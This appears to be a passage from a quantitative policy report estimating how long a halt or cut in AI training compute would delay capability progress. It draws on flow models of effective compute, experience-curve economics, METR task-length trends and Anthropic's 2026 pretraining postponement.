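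If the result holds, how fast methods improve during a ban on large runs depends on the size of the runs still allowed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of $10^{16}$ FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over eleven years, or 31 percent a year. At the scale of 2023's large runs, the improvement was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Most of that larger gain came from just two changes in the eleven years, so a ten-year halt would probably include at least one such change, but a one-year halt would probably include none.

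However, researchers may still be able to discover a technique at small scale even if it helps most at large scale. The transformer produced the largest scale-dependent gain that the team found, yet it was one of the less compute-intensive discoveries in the catalogue. Its inventors used about 1 percent of the computing speed that an eight-H100 limit would allow, and it outperforms the LSTM even in tiny models. Researchers under a strict cap could have found it, benefited modestly, and gained the rest of the benefit when the cap was lifted.

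Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods don't help until training runs grow. Suppose capability equals the size of a training run multiplied by the quality of the methods, but quality counts only up to the size of the run. Both start at 1. During a halt, run size stays at 1 while quality rises to 10, and capability stays at 1. Once developers can do a run ten times as large, capability jumps to 100. If researchers had found nothing during the halt, the same run would have reached only 10. Slow progress during a halt is therefore weak evidence that there will be little catch-up afterwards.

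The case depends on researchers recognising methods whose value they can't yet see. As the earlier mixture-of-experts example suggested, they might discard some of the best ones, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a few could look harmful in small tests. The opposite mistake is also common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a crux in the debate over whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion, and it matters just as much for a halt. After a ban on large runs, developers would have a list of promising methods, some of which would fail when first tested at large scale.

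A long halt might also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that recent methods may help large runs more than small ones because labs were planning large runs. With compute scarce, labs would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs. Any that also worked well at large scale would add to the catch-up.

### Better data and further training

Researchers improve training data as well as model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined the model recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 to train small models, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per run. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Because the runs were so small, a cap like the one in Scher's draft would not have stopped anyone from finding these gains.

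Work on data may therefore continue more easily than work on new designs, but it is less clear how much it would help once large runs resume. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Most of the datasets they tested are also selections from the same web crawl, which limits how much better a selection can get. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, might get around that limit, but Patel and Han didn't test it.

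There is more direct evidence that capability can rise while run size stays the same. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores substantially higher on a standard knowledge test, which implies gains of 2- to 5-fold a year. Counting all stages of training, Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. A tenfold rate is much faster than the 3.5-fold used so far and would make catch-up quicker.

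Some of this progress depends on having larger models to learn from. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the output of a bigger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 percent of the training compute. This shows up as a large gain in efficiency, but it doesn't by itself produce a model better than the teacher. If a halt stopped anyone from training stronger teachers, developers could keep reproducing existing capabilities with less compute for some time, and observers who saw compute requirements fall might overestimate how much the best models would improve after the halt.

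OpenAI's recent history is the closest thing to a test. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its flagship models improved only through later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Progress clearly didn't depend on larger pretraining runs. But OpenAI was also using more and more compute for reinforcement learning, and a ban on large training runs would presumably cover that compute too.

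During a ban on large training runs, developers could also use spare chips to run AI agents that search for better methods. METR has tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than human contributors did. Agents may do better on data, where a researcher can try many selections and measure which one works. So far, though, the test gives little support to the idea that plentiful chips and small experiments would be enough to keep methods improving at full speed.

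### From an idea to a stronger model

A better training method doesn't improve any model until somebody uses it to train one, and many calculations about catch-up leave this step out.

They do so because of how they calculate effective compute. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute, as Open Philanthropy did in an influential takeoff report, is correct for a run that is about to start. Several models of AI progress, however, apply the formula to the whole stock of past training:

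$$E = C\,S.$$

Here $E$ is effective compute, $C$ is all the training compute a developer has spent so far, and $S$ is software efficiency. If researchers double $S$, $E$ doubles at once, as if every earlier run had used the new method.

The alternative treats training as a flow:

$$\dot{E} = T\,S.$$

$T$ is the training compute a developer uses per year, and $\dot{E}$ is how fast effective compute grows. A new method makes each unit of later training more valuable but doesn't change the value of past training.

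The difference matters most when training stops. Suppose $T$ is constant except during a one-year halt, and software efficiency improves tenfold a year throughout, as in Epoch AI's best guess. In the stock model, the halt hardly matters. A year of training adds little to a large total, and if $C$ is treated as fixed, capability rises tenfold during the halt and there is no retained delay. (If the missed year would have added a fifth to the total, the delay would be about one month.)

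In the flow model, set effective compute at the start of the halt to 1 and measure $t$ in years from then. Without a halt it would grow as $10^t$, reaching 10 after a year. The halt removes the 9 units that developers would have added in that year, so after they resume, effective compute is $10^t - 9$. The retained delay, in years, is

$$t - \log_{10}\left(10^t - 9\right).$$

On the day training resumes, $t$ is 1 and the delay is the full year. Six months later the delay is 1.7 months, and a year after training resumes it is half a month. The table compares these delays with those under other assumptions. Each figure is how much later developers reach the capability they have at that time than they would have without the pause.

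| Assumption | Delay when training resumes (months) | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock model, software improves tenfold a year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow model, software improves tenfold a year | 12 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Flow model, software improves 3.5-fold a year | 12 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Flow model, tenfold a year but half speed during the halt | 12 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Flow model, software stops during the halt | 12 | 12 | 12 |

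These are calculations, not forecasts, but they separate two easily confused effects. New methods are useful only after developers train models with them, which causes a delay that is large at first and then mostly disappears. Missing research causes a lasting delay. When software improves at half speed during the halt, developers miss six months of progress on methods, and the delay never falls below six months.

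The algebra is the same as in Gan's model of a research halt, with methods in place of chips. Catch-up is faster here because software efficiency grows tenfold a year, while research capacity in Gan's scenario only doubles. If training compute also quadrupled each year as chips accumulated, the delay six months after the restart would be about half a month.

The flow model also implies an abrupt restart. On the first day after the halt, effective compute grows ten times as fast as usual, because developers are applying methods ten times better to a model that is a year old. They take 3.3 months to reach the level they would have reached by the end of the halt if they had not stopped. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* likewise finds that stored-up software efficiency is the largest kind of overhang and the one developers use up fastest.

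In practice, the first few months would probably be slower than the equation implies, because it treats all training as one continuous run that gets a little better every day. Developers often start new models from scratch and can't use them until the run is well advanced. Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* lists the months needed to train each new generation as one of two main obstacles to very rapid progress, though it describes workarounds as plausible, partly because better algorithms make training runs more efficient. In the example with tenfold software progress, discarding the old model and starting again from zero delays the level due at the end of the halt by only eight more days, because the old model represents so little effective compute by then. The delay would be much longer if methods had barely improved.

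Some improvements behave as the stock model assumes. A developer can give a finished model better tools or instructions, or a short round of extra training, and see the benefit within days or weeks. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single improvement made after pretraining typically helps as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. If a halt covered only large training runs, developers could still use these improvements as they found them, so part of the progress would happen during the halt instead of accumulating until it ended.

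### When developers keep a tenth of their compute

A government might cut research compute sharply instead of stopping research. The stock model handles this badly too. If a tenfold cut in spending reduces $C$ tenfold, the model overstates the slowdown, because capability collapses overnight even though developers still have their existing AI models. If $C$ stays the same, the model understates the slowdown, because capability keeps rising at close to the rate of software progress even though developers have only a tenth of the compute to apply new methods.

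The flow model gives an answer in between. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. A 2026 calculation changed this model to use the flow equation, then cut compute for experiments, AI researchers and training runs tenfold. Takeoff became about six times slower in the median case, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. This is relative to a path where compute and labour stay at their old level, so the estimate leaves out growth in chips.

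A short derivation shows where a number like six comes from. Software efficiency improves according to

$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = \frac{R}{S^{\beta}},$$

where $R$ is research effort and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Let $k$ be the factor by which compute falls, here 10. Research effort falls by less, by a factor of $k^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly research depends on compute.

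Progress drops tenfold at first, because training is ten times slower. It then partly recovers, since methods are still improving faster than capability is, and eventually the two grow at the same rate. Call the lasting slowdown $N$. The growth rate of capability is $TS/E$. For a developer with $k$ times less training compute to be only $N$ times slower at the same capability, its software must be $k/N$ times better. It can be better because the developer took longer to get there. But better software is harder to improve, so software progress at that capability is slower by a factor of $k^{\alpha}(k/N)^{\beta}$. As software and capability now grow at the same rate, this factor must also equal $N$, which gives

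$$N = k^{(\alpha+\beta)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If ideas never get harder to find, $\beta$ is 0 and the slowdown is only $k^{\alpha}$, the fall in research effort. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, developers can't make up for lost compute with better methods, and the slowdown approaches the full factor of $k$.

The next table shows $N$ for a tenfold cut with different values of the two exponents.

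| | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| $\alpha = 0.4$ | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| $\alpha = 0.7$ | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

Interviews and surveys of AI researchers suggest that they would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, which puts $\alpha$ near 0.4. For $\beta$, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which implies a value of 1 and a fivefold slowdown. If software efficiency has instead grown tenfold a year for the same growth in effort, ideas are easier to find, $\beta$ is about 0.5, and the slowdown is closer to fourfold. Uncertainty about the current speed of software progress is also the main reason for the wide interval around the sixfold estimate. But $\alpha$ may be higher during takeoff, when AI researchers are plentiful and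 compute for experiments limits their progress. The same calculation gives a slowdown of about fivefold, not sixfold, for a cut two years before AI fully automates coding.

The same approach can estimate the delay that remains after a temporary cut in compute. Suppose compute falls tenfold for one year and then returns to normal, $\alpha$ is 0.4, and software would otherwise have improved tenfold a year. During the cut, software improves 2.5-fold and developers make less than two months' worth of normal progress, so they are 10.3 months behind when it ends. A year later they are still 7.5 months behind. The delay eventually settles at about 7.2 months, or somewhat less if ideas get harder to find, because developers who are behind still have easier ideas left to find.

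The delay here lasts much longer than in the earlier example, where a complete halt on training left half a month of delay after a year. It lasts longer even though developers kept a tenth of their training compute, because the cut also covered experiments. Slowing research on methods does more to produce a lasting delay than stopping the large training runs that apply those methods.

### What people learn only by doing it

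This report has so far treated a method as available once somebody discovers it. Making it work in a very large training run also takes practical skill, much of which never appears in papers.

Patel and Han describe how, as runs get bigger, training becomes unstable, memory and network capacity run out, and a run that should take weeks becomes too slow to finish. In their view, much research on model design has been about removing such obstacles so that developers can use more compute at all. Published recipes don't remove all of them. When Patel and Han trained their own implementation of GPT-3 on one of the older datasets, it was unstable even at a tiny fraction of the original's size. Gundlach and colleagues also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with an older training procedure, though other researchers have since shown that with the right settings the procedure works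 almost as well as the modern one.

Relying on small experiments can also mislead a whole field. In 2020, researchers published a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. It recommended too little data for large runs, partly because it was derived from small models. A better rule followed in 2022, and this correction accounts for the 3.7-fold gain at the scale of 2023's large runs. With software improving 3.5-fold a year, a mistake of that size is equivalent to losing about a year of progress. Researchers under a cap would have to rely on such extrapolations and could find the errors only after the cap ended.

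Even a leading lab under no restrictions can struggle with pretraining. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI spent 18 months on one base model and has since "fixed their pretraining problems". This suggests that plenty of chips, money and experienced staff are not always enough for quick success. It doesn't show that skill fades with disuse, since OpenAI was working on pretraining for at least part of that time.

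How much this adds to the delay depends on whether developers lose time or efficiency. Suppose software improves tenfold a year in the flow model, and the first three months of training after the one-year halt fail completely. Six months after the restart, developers are 3.9 months behind instead of 1.7, but after a year they are only one month behind, because they recover from a failed start in the same way as from the halt itself. If instead every run wastes half its compute because nobody remembers how to run the cluster well, developers stay about 3.6 months behind until they solve the problem. If software improved only 3.5-fold a year, the same waste would leave them 6.6 months behind.

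Which skills are most at risk depends on the kind of halt. If a ban covers only the largest runs, the same teams keep training smaller models and running their data centres for customers. They lose practice mainly with problems that appear at the largest scale. A ban on all capability research would do more damage, especially if it lasted for years, because teams would break up and people would move to other work. There is little evidence on how quickly that would erode an AI lab's abilities.

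Written records and AI systems should preserve some of this knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. With AI doing much of the coding, more of the work is recorded in code and logs, and the models that helped write the code would still be available after a halt. They could help a new team repeat the last large run. They would be much less useful for predicting what might go wrong in a run ten times larger, because nobody would have tried one.

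## Why past data barely separate elapsed time from accumulated inputs

Estimates of how fast AI improves come from years in which nearly every input was growing. The cumulative-inputs and calendar-time models can fit those years equally well. Their predictions differ for periods when the inputs stop, but past data include almost no such periods.

The problem is older than AI, and the algebra takes two lines. Suppose the cost of a product falls as a power of $x$, the number of units made so far, and that $x$ grows exponentially with time $t$:

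$$\text{cost} = x^{-w}, \qquad x = e^{gt}$$

$$\text{cost} = e^{-wgt}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of $x$, and $w$ measures how strongly cost responds to accumulated production. The first line relates cost to accumulated production and the second relates it to time, but they describe the same curve. If total output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by 20 percent every three years. Nobody can tell from the curve whether accumulated production or time is responsible. If the factories then close for three years, the first law predicts no change in cost and the second predicts another 20 percent fall.

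### Wright's law and Moore's law

Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of aircraft falls as cumulative production rises, and economists now apply *Wright's law* to many products. *Moore's law* began as an observation about computer chips. In its general form, it holds that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time, regardless of production or spending.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data before a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. The errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

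Past data barely separate the two laws because production of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially. The economist Sahal had pointed out in 1979 that such growth makes the laws equivalent, with Wright's exponent equal to the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which cumulative production grows. Nagy and colleagues calculated this ratio for each technology and found that it closely matched the exponent they had measured directly. They conclude that separating the laws would require more cases of non-exponential production growth than their database contained. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

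Combining the laws doesn't solve the problem. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula with both a time term and an experience term. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. When time and experience rise together, a regression can attribute progress to them in many different proportions that fit the data equally well.

Ups and downs in production give limited help in separating the effects of time and experience, because cumulative production smooths them out. Causation also runs in reverse, since falling prices make people buy more. Suppose costs and prices fall by 5 percent a year for reasons unrelated to experience, each 1 percent fall in price raises sales by 1 percent, and demand also grows by 5 percent a year on its own. Production then grows by about 10 percent a year. An analyst who plotted cost against cumulative production would conclude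 that each doubling cuts costs by 29 percent, although experience has no effect. In AI, progress similarly raises revenue, which pays for more compute, so some of the growth in compute is a result of progress as well as a cause.

### Wartime production as a test

To separate the laws, researchers need production to change sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found such a case in American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the government chose what to buy according to battlefield needs. A War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Production then levelled off and fell, so it did not follow an exponential curve.

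One example is an armoured car that Ford began to build in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. The current rate of production therefore can't have been the main cause, but either accumulated experience or the passage of time could have been.

To divide the credit, Lafond and colleagues estimated

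$$\Delta \log c = -a - b\,\Delta \log Z,$$

where $c$ is cost per unit, $Z$ is cumulative production, $\Delta$ means the change from one month to the next, $a$ is the monthly fall in cost that would occur without any new experience, and $b$ is the effect of experience. They used three datasets. The last column of the table is a calculation from their results. It gives the delay in later cost reductions if production had stopped for a year while the time trend continued, and experience had then resumed growing at its old percentage rate.

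| Data | Series | Share of cost decline due to time | Delay from a one-year halt (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 33% | 8.0 |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 60% | 4.8 |
| War Department contract prices | 7 | 54% | 5.5 |

The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps the earlier conclusion that experience and time mattered about equally. If AI worked the same way, a halt would cause a lasting delay of roughly half its length, which is between the predictions of the two pure laws.

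The exact split between experience and time is uncertain, partly because the two rose together even in wartime, with correlations between 59 and 86 percent. When Lafond and colleagues let each contract category have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared from the contract data, though with wide margins of error. The results also depend on how much experience factories had before the war, which the researchers had to estimate. They think the share due to time could exceed about 70 percent only under implausible assumptions. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues did not find this in their wider data.

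The time trend covers everything outside the experience of making a particular product, including ideas from other industries and probably some military research, which the authors could not measure separately. That outside work would have continued if one factory had closed, but a ban on all capability research would stop much of the equivalent work in AI, so it could leave a longer delay than the table implies. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas AI developers keep changing theirs.

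### From compute to task length

The same problem arises with METR's measure of how long a software task AI agents can complete. Task length and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues make two assumptions to derive a causal rule from this pattern.

They first assume that task length $Y$ depends only on effective compute, so that $Y = F(SC)$, where $S$ is software efficiency, $C$ is training compute, and $F$ is some smooth function. If $g_Y$, $g_S$ and $g_C$ are the growth rates of these quantities, then

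$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_S).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which task length rises when training compute rises by one percent and methods stay the same.

Their second assumption is that research progress depends on compute for experiments, $Q$, and not on the supply of researchers:

$$g_S = \text{constant} \times \frac{Q^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}.$$

This is the earlier equation for software progress, with $Q^{\lambda}$ as research effort. Software can improve at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means $g_S = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_Q$. If developers also keep the same split between training and experiments, both kinds of compute grow at one rate, $g$, and

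$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

Task length and compute both grew at constant rates, so $\gamma$ must have been constant too. This gives the rule that task length grows in proportion to compute.

The constant growth rates come from the data, but the causal link is an assumption. The same history would also fit an account in which software efficiency rose 3.5-fold a year regardless of how many experiments developers ran. Under that account, if training compute had been growing fourfold a year and its growth rate halved, the growth rate of task length would fall by only about a quarter, rather than by half.

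Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their theory by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family use nearly the same methods, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. The team fitted the logarithm of task length against the logarithm of training compute, using one slope for all 30 data points but a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. That slope accounted for 90.6 percent of the variation left after allowing for the different starting levels.

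The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because all the Llama models trained on the same amount of text. Larger models need more text to use their compute well. The team therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training performance, and R² rose to 0.949. The fitted $\gamma$ is about 0.45, so ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks about 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same.

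Models from the same period differ greatly in capability when their training compute differs, which is evidence against the purest calendar-time model. But growth in training compute explains only about half the growth in effective compute. The rest comes from better methods, and the test doesn't show where those come from. The team calls the evidence limited. It covers only two model families, and most of the task lengths were estimated from other benchmarks. The team measured the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

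### What the compute forecast implies

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that slower compute growth will delay agents' ability to do month-long tasks by four years, from 2029 to 2033. The delay grows to seven years if agents must succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half. At any given date, agents can do only shorter tasks at the higher success rate, so they have further to go when compute growth slows, as both OpenAI's projections and longer lead times suggest it will.

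The team also checked what happens if the supply of researchers matters. They used estimates for OpenAI that give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research, and assumed that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. They found that halving compute growth would then slow the growth of task length by about 45 percent instead of 50. But this check includes only human staff. If AI systems can do research and their number or skill grows quickly, methods could improve faster than the rule allows. The team acknowledges that its model excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

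The delays get longer if extra compute becomes less useful at larger scales, as the flattening at the top of the plot might suggest. A curve that allows for this fits the data slightly better and raises the forecast delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability from two years to seven. The change to the curve is small and well within what the data allow.

The rule describes long-run growth and is a poor guide to a short halt. If the amount of compute stayed fixed for a year, the rule would predict no growth in task length, but developers could still run experiments with the chips they had. If software had been improving 3.5-fold a year and $\beta$ is 1, the research equation above implies a 2.25-fold improvement during the year of fixed compute, enough to increase task length by about 45 percent. At the old trend, task length would have more than tripled in a year.

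### How 2026 compares

Task length grew faster in 2026 than either the old trend or the compute rule would suggest. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 2019–2025 trend implied tasks of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had already reached about 12 hours.

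*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's evidence. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about twice what the old trend implied for the end of the year. At that rate, two more doublings would bring models to month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, well before the old trend's 2029 date.

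Neither simple law easily explains the recent faster doubling. A calendar-time model that doubles every seven months has already failed, though one could draw a steeper curve through the new points. Under the compute rule, halving the doubling time would require compute to grow almost twice as fast as before, so if R&D compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow about 15-fold a year. Chip sales, which grew 2.5-fold a year, show no sign of such an increase. The rule could still hold if the compute most relevant to these tasks, such as compute for reinforcement learning, grew much faster than the total, but Whitfill and colleagues assume that the shares of total compute stay fixed.

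Another possibility is that AI itself now speeds up research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably caused much of this acceleration but found no decisive evidence. If METR is right, help from AI is an accumulated input that the compute-only model leaves out. That would support the broader view that progress depends on inputs, but weaken the assumption that experimental compute is the only input that limits research.

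The measurements are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, though the November update added longer ones. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent after accounting for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. It also found that a plausible systematic error could move the task lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

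Multiplying task length by the same factor may also take more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models could have crossed the easy range quickly without any unusual growth in compute. Today's best models are far beyond that range, so this effect can't explain the acceleration of 2026.

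Success on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. A law that fits one measure of capability may therefore fail on another. The compute forecast's main prediction, that progress slows after compute growth falls, has not been tested on any measure.

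### Looking for a rebound elsewhere

Another way to separate the laws is to look for technologies that stopped improving for outside reasons and then started again. Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts, looking for a clear trend, an interruption from outside the technology, and then rapid growth back to the trend as developers used better inputs. He found no good example.

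The closest case to an AI pause was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engines had improved greatly by then, and jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly over the next two years. The record still did not quite reach its old trend, and another pause followed. Fast cars use a negligible share of the world's jet engines, so the interruption did not slow engine development. A halt in AI would remove a much larger share of the demand for AI chips, so it could slow chip development.

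Fibre-optic cables fit the expected curve better, because progress paused and then fully returned to trend. But the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three design changes at once. Heninger also considered alcohol production during Prohibition in the United States, when industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing. He could not find usable cost data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

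Heninger's search is only weak evidence that AI would not rebound. Most of his graphs came from the Performance Curve Database, in which Nagy and colleagues had found few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth. A search through mostly uninterrupted histories will find few rebounds even if rebounds usually follow interruptions. The search is better evidence against treating a full rebound as the normal result, since nobody has produced a clear example of one. Heninger also notes that governments seldom lift a ban completely. For instance, strict guidelines replaced the pause on recombinant DNA experiments that biologists began in 1974.

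### Experiments that would separate the laws

In a direct test, researchers would take a complete training recipe from several years ago, including its data, and use it for a run a hundred times as large as the original. They would also train models with a current recipe at both sizes. If the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues found holds, the hundredfold increase should let models complete tasks about eight times as long with either recipe.

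If the old recipe gains much less than that, developers who leave a halt with many new chips but no new methods will not catch up much. The comparison would also measure how much more valuable new methods become at larger scales, which researchers can only extrapolate from small experiments. The large runs would be expensive, and the old recipe might need repairs to work at the new size. Researchers would have to decide how many repairs they could make before it no longer counted as the old recipe.

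To learn why methods improved, which retraining would not reveal, a developer could give similar research teams different amounts of experimental compute for six months and compare how much each improved software efficiency. If $\beta$ is 1, a team with a tenth of the compute would work at about a ninth of the speed under the compute-only model, but at about half the speed under the version that gives labour two-thirds of the weight. The experiment could easily distinguish the two versions, even though they give similar forecasts for a gradual slowdown. The teams would have to work without seeing each other's results, or the team with less compute could borrow the other's discoveries. A second comparison, with equal compute but different numbers of AI agents, would test whether help from AI can replace experiments.

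Accidents could also provide evidence. If a fire or a late delivery of electrical equipment kept one developer from using a new data centre for six months, its compute would change for reasons unrelated to its research, much as battlefield needs changed wartime production. Researchers could then check whether the developer stayed behind similar developers after the data centre opened. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, six months without any progress would leave the developer's models completing tasks about a third as long as those its competitors' models can complete. That gap would be large enough to detect if all the models took the same tests. A six-week interruption would leave the tasks only about a quarter shorter, which current measurements could easily miss.

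## What models say about the delays proposed and made in 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while research continued. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

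That may be true of the race, but the effect on dangerous AI looks tiny. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's median estimate is a delay of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay.

### Why so little of the six weeks survives

Anthropic stopped only one stage of the work, the big training run. Its researchers can still test methods, improve data and train existing models further with reinforcement learning, and they can use chips that the run would have occupied. The run then starts in January with whatever they have found since November.

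The flow model of training, used earlier for a one-year halt, can also be applied to a developer that stops all training for six weeks. If software efficiency keeps improving tenfold a year, the developer is 12 days behind six months after training resumes, and less than four days behind after a year. Anthropic's delay is milder because the later stages of training continue.

Anthropic also loses six weeks of help from the new model. If researchers would have worked 6 percent faster with it than with the current one, they lose between two and three days of progress over those 42 days. If they would have worked 25 percent faster, they lose more than a week. So the estimate depends on how much one new base model speeds up research, which is hard to know before anyone has trained it.

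The group's slight underestimate could come from the stock equation described earlier. If the group's current model still uses that equation, it would understate the setback from any training delay.

The estimate of two to three days could also be too high. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages anyway. Another pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could matter more than the postponed run, because lost research delays progress for longer than lost training does.

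OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed an industry-wide limit on pretraining progress. Developers would agree not to go below a set level of *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a version lasting at least a few months and judge it good but weaker than other proposals. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining. Developers could also game the measure, because a model that never used the letter Z, for example, might be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

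### A wait for every new model

Amodei also proposes that after training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The last column of the table shows their results, beside Lifland's estimates for two earlier milestones.

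| Length of each wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 60-day wait here delays superintelligence by more than twice that long, while Anthropic's six-week postponement delays it by only days. These ratios are not comparable because Anthropic is postponing one training run once, whereas the waiting rule applies to every new model and holds research back for as long as it is in force. Lifland's figures for longer waits also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which goes further than Amodei's proposal.

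A rough formula explains the size of these delays. Let $p$ be progress so far and $v(p)$ the speed of progress when researchers can use the newest model. With a wait of length $\tau$, they use a model that is behind the newest one by about $v\tau$, the progress made during the wait. Each unit of progress then takes

$$\frac{1}{v(p - v\tau)} \approx \frac{1}{v(p)} + \tau\,\frac{v'(p)}{v(p)}.$$

The last term is the extra time. Adding it up from the start of the rule to a milestone gives

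$$\text{delay} \approx \tau \ln\frac{v_{\text{end}}}{v_{\text{start}}}.$$

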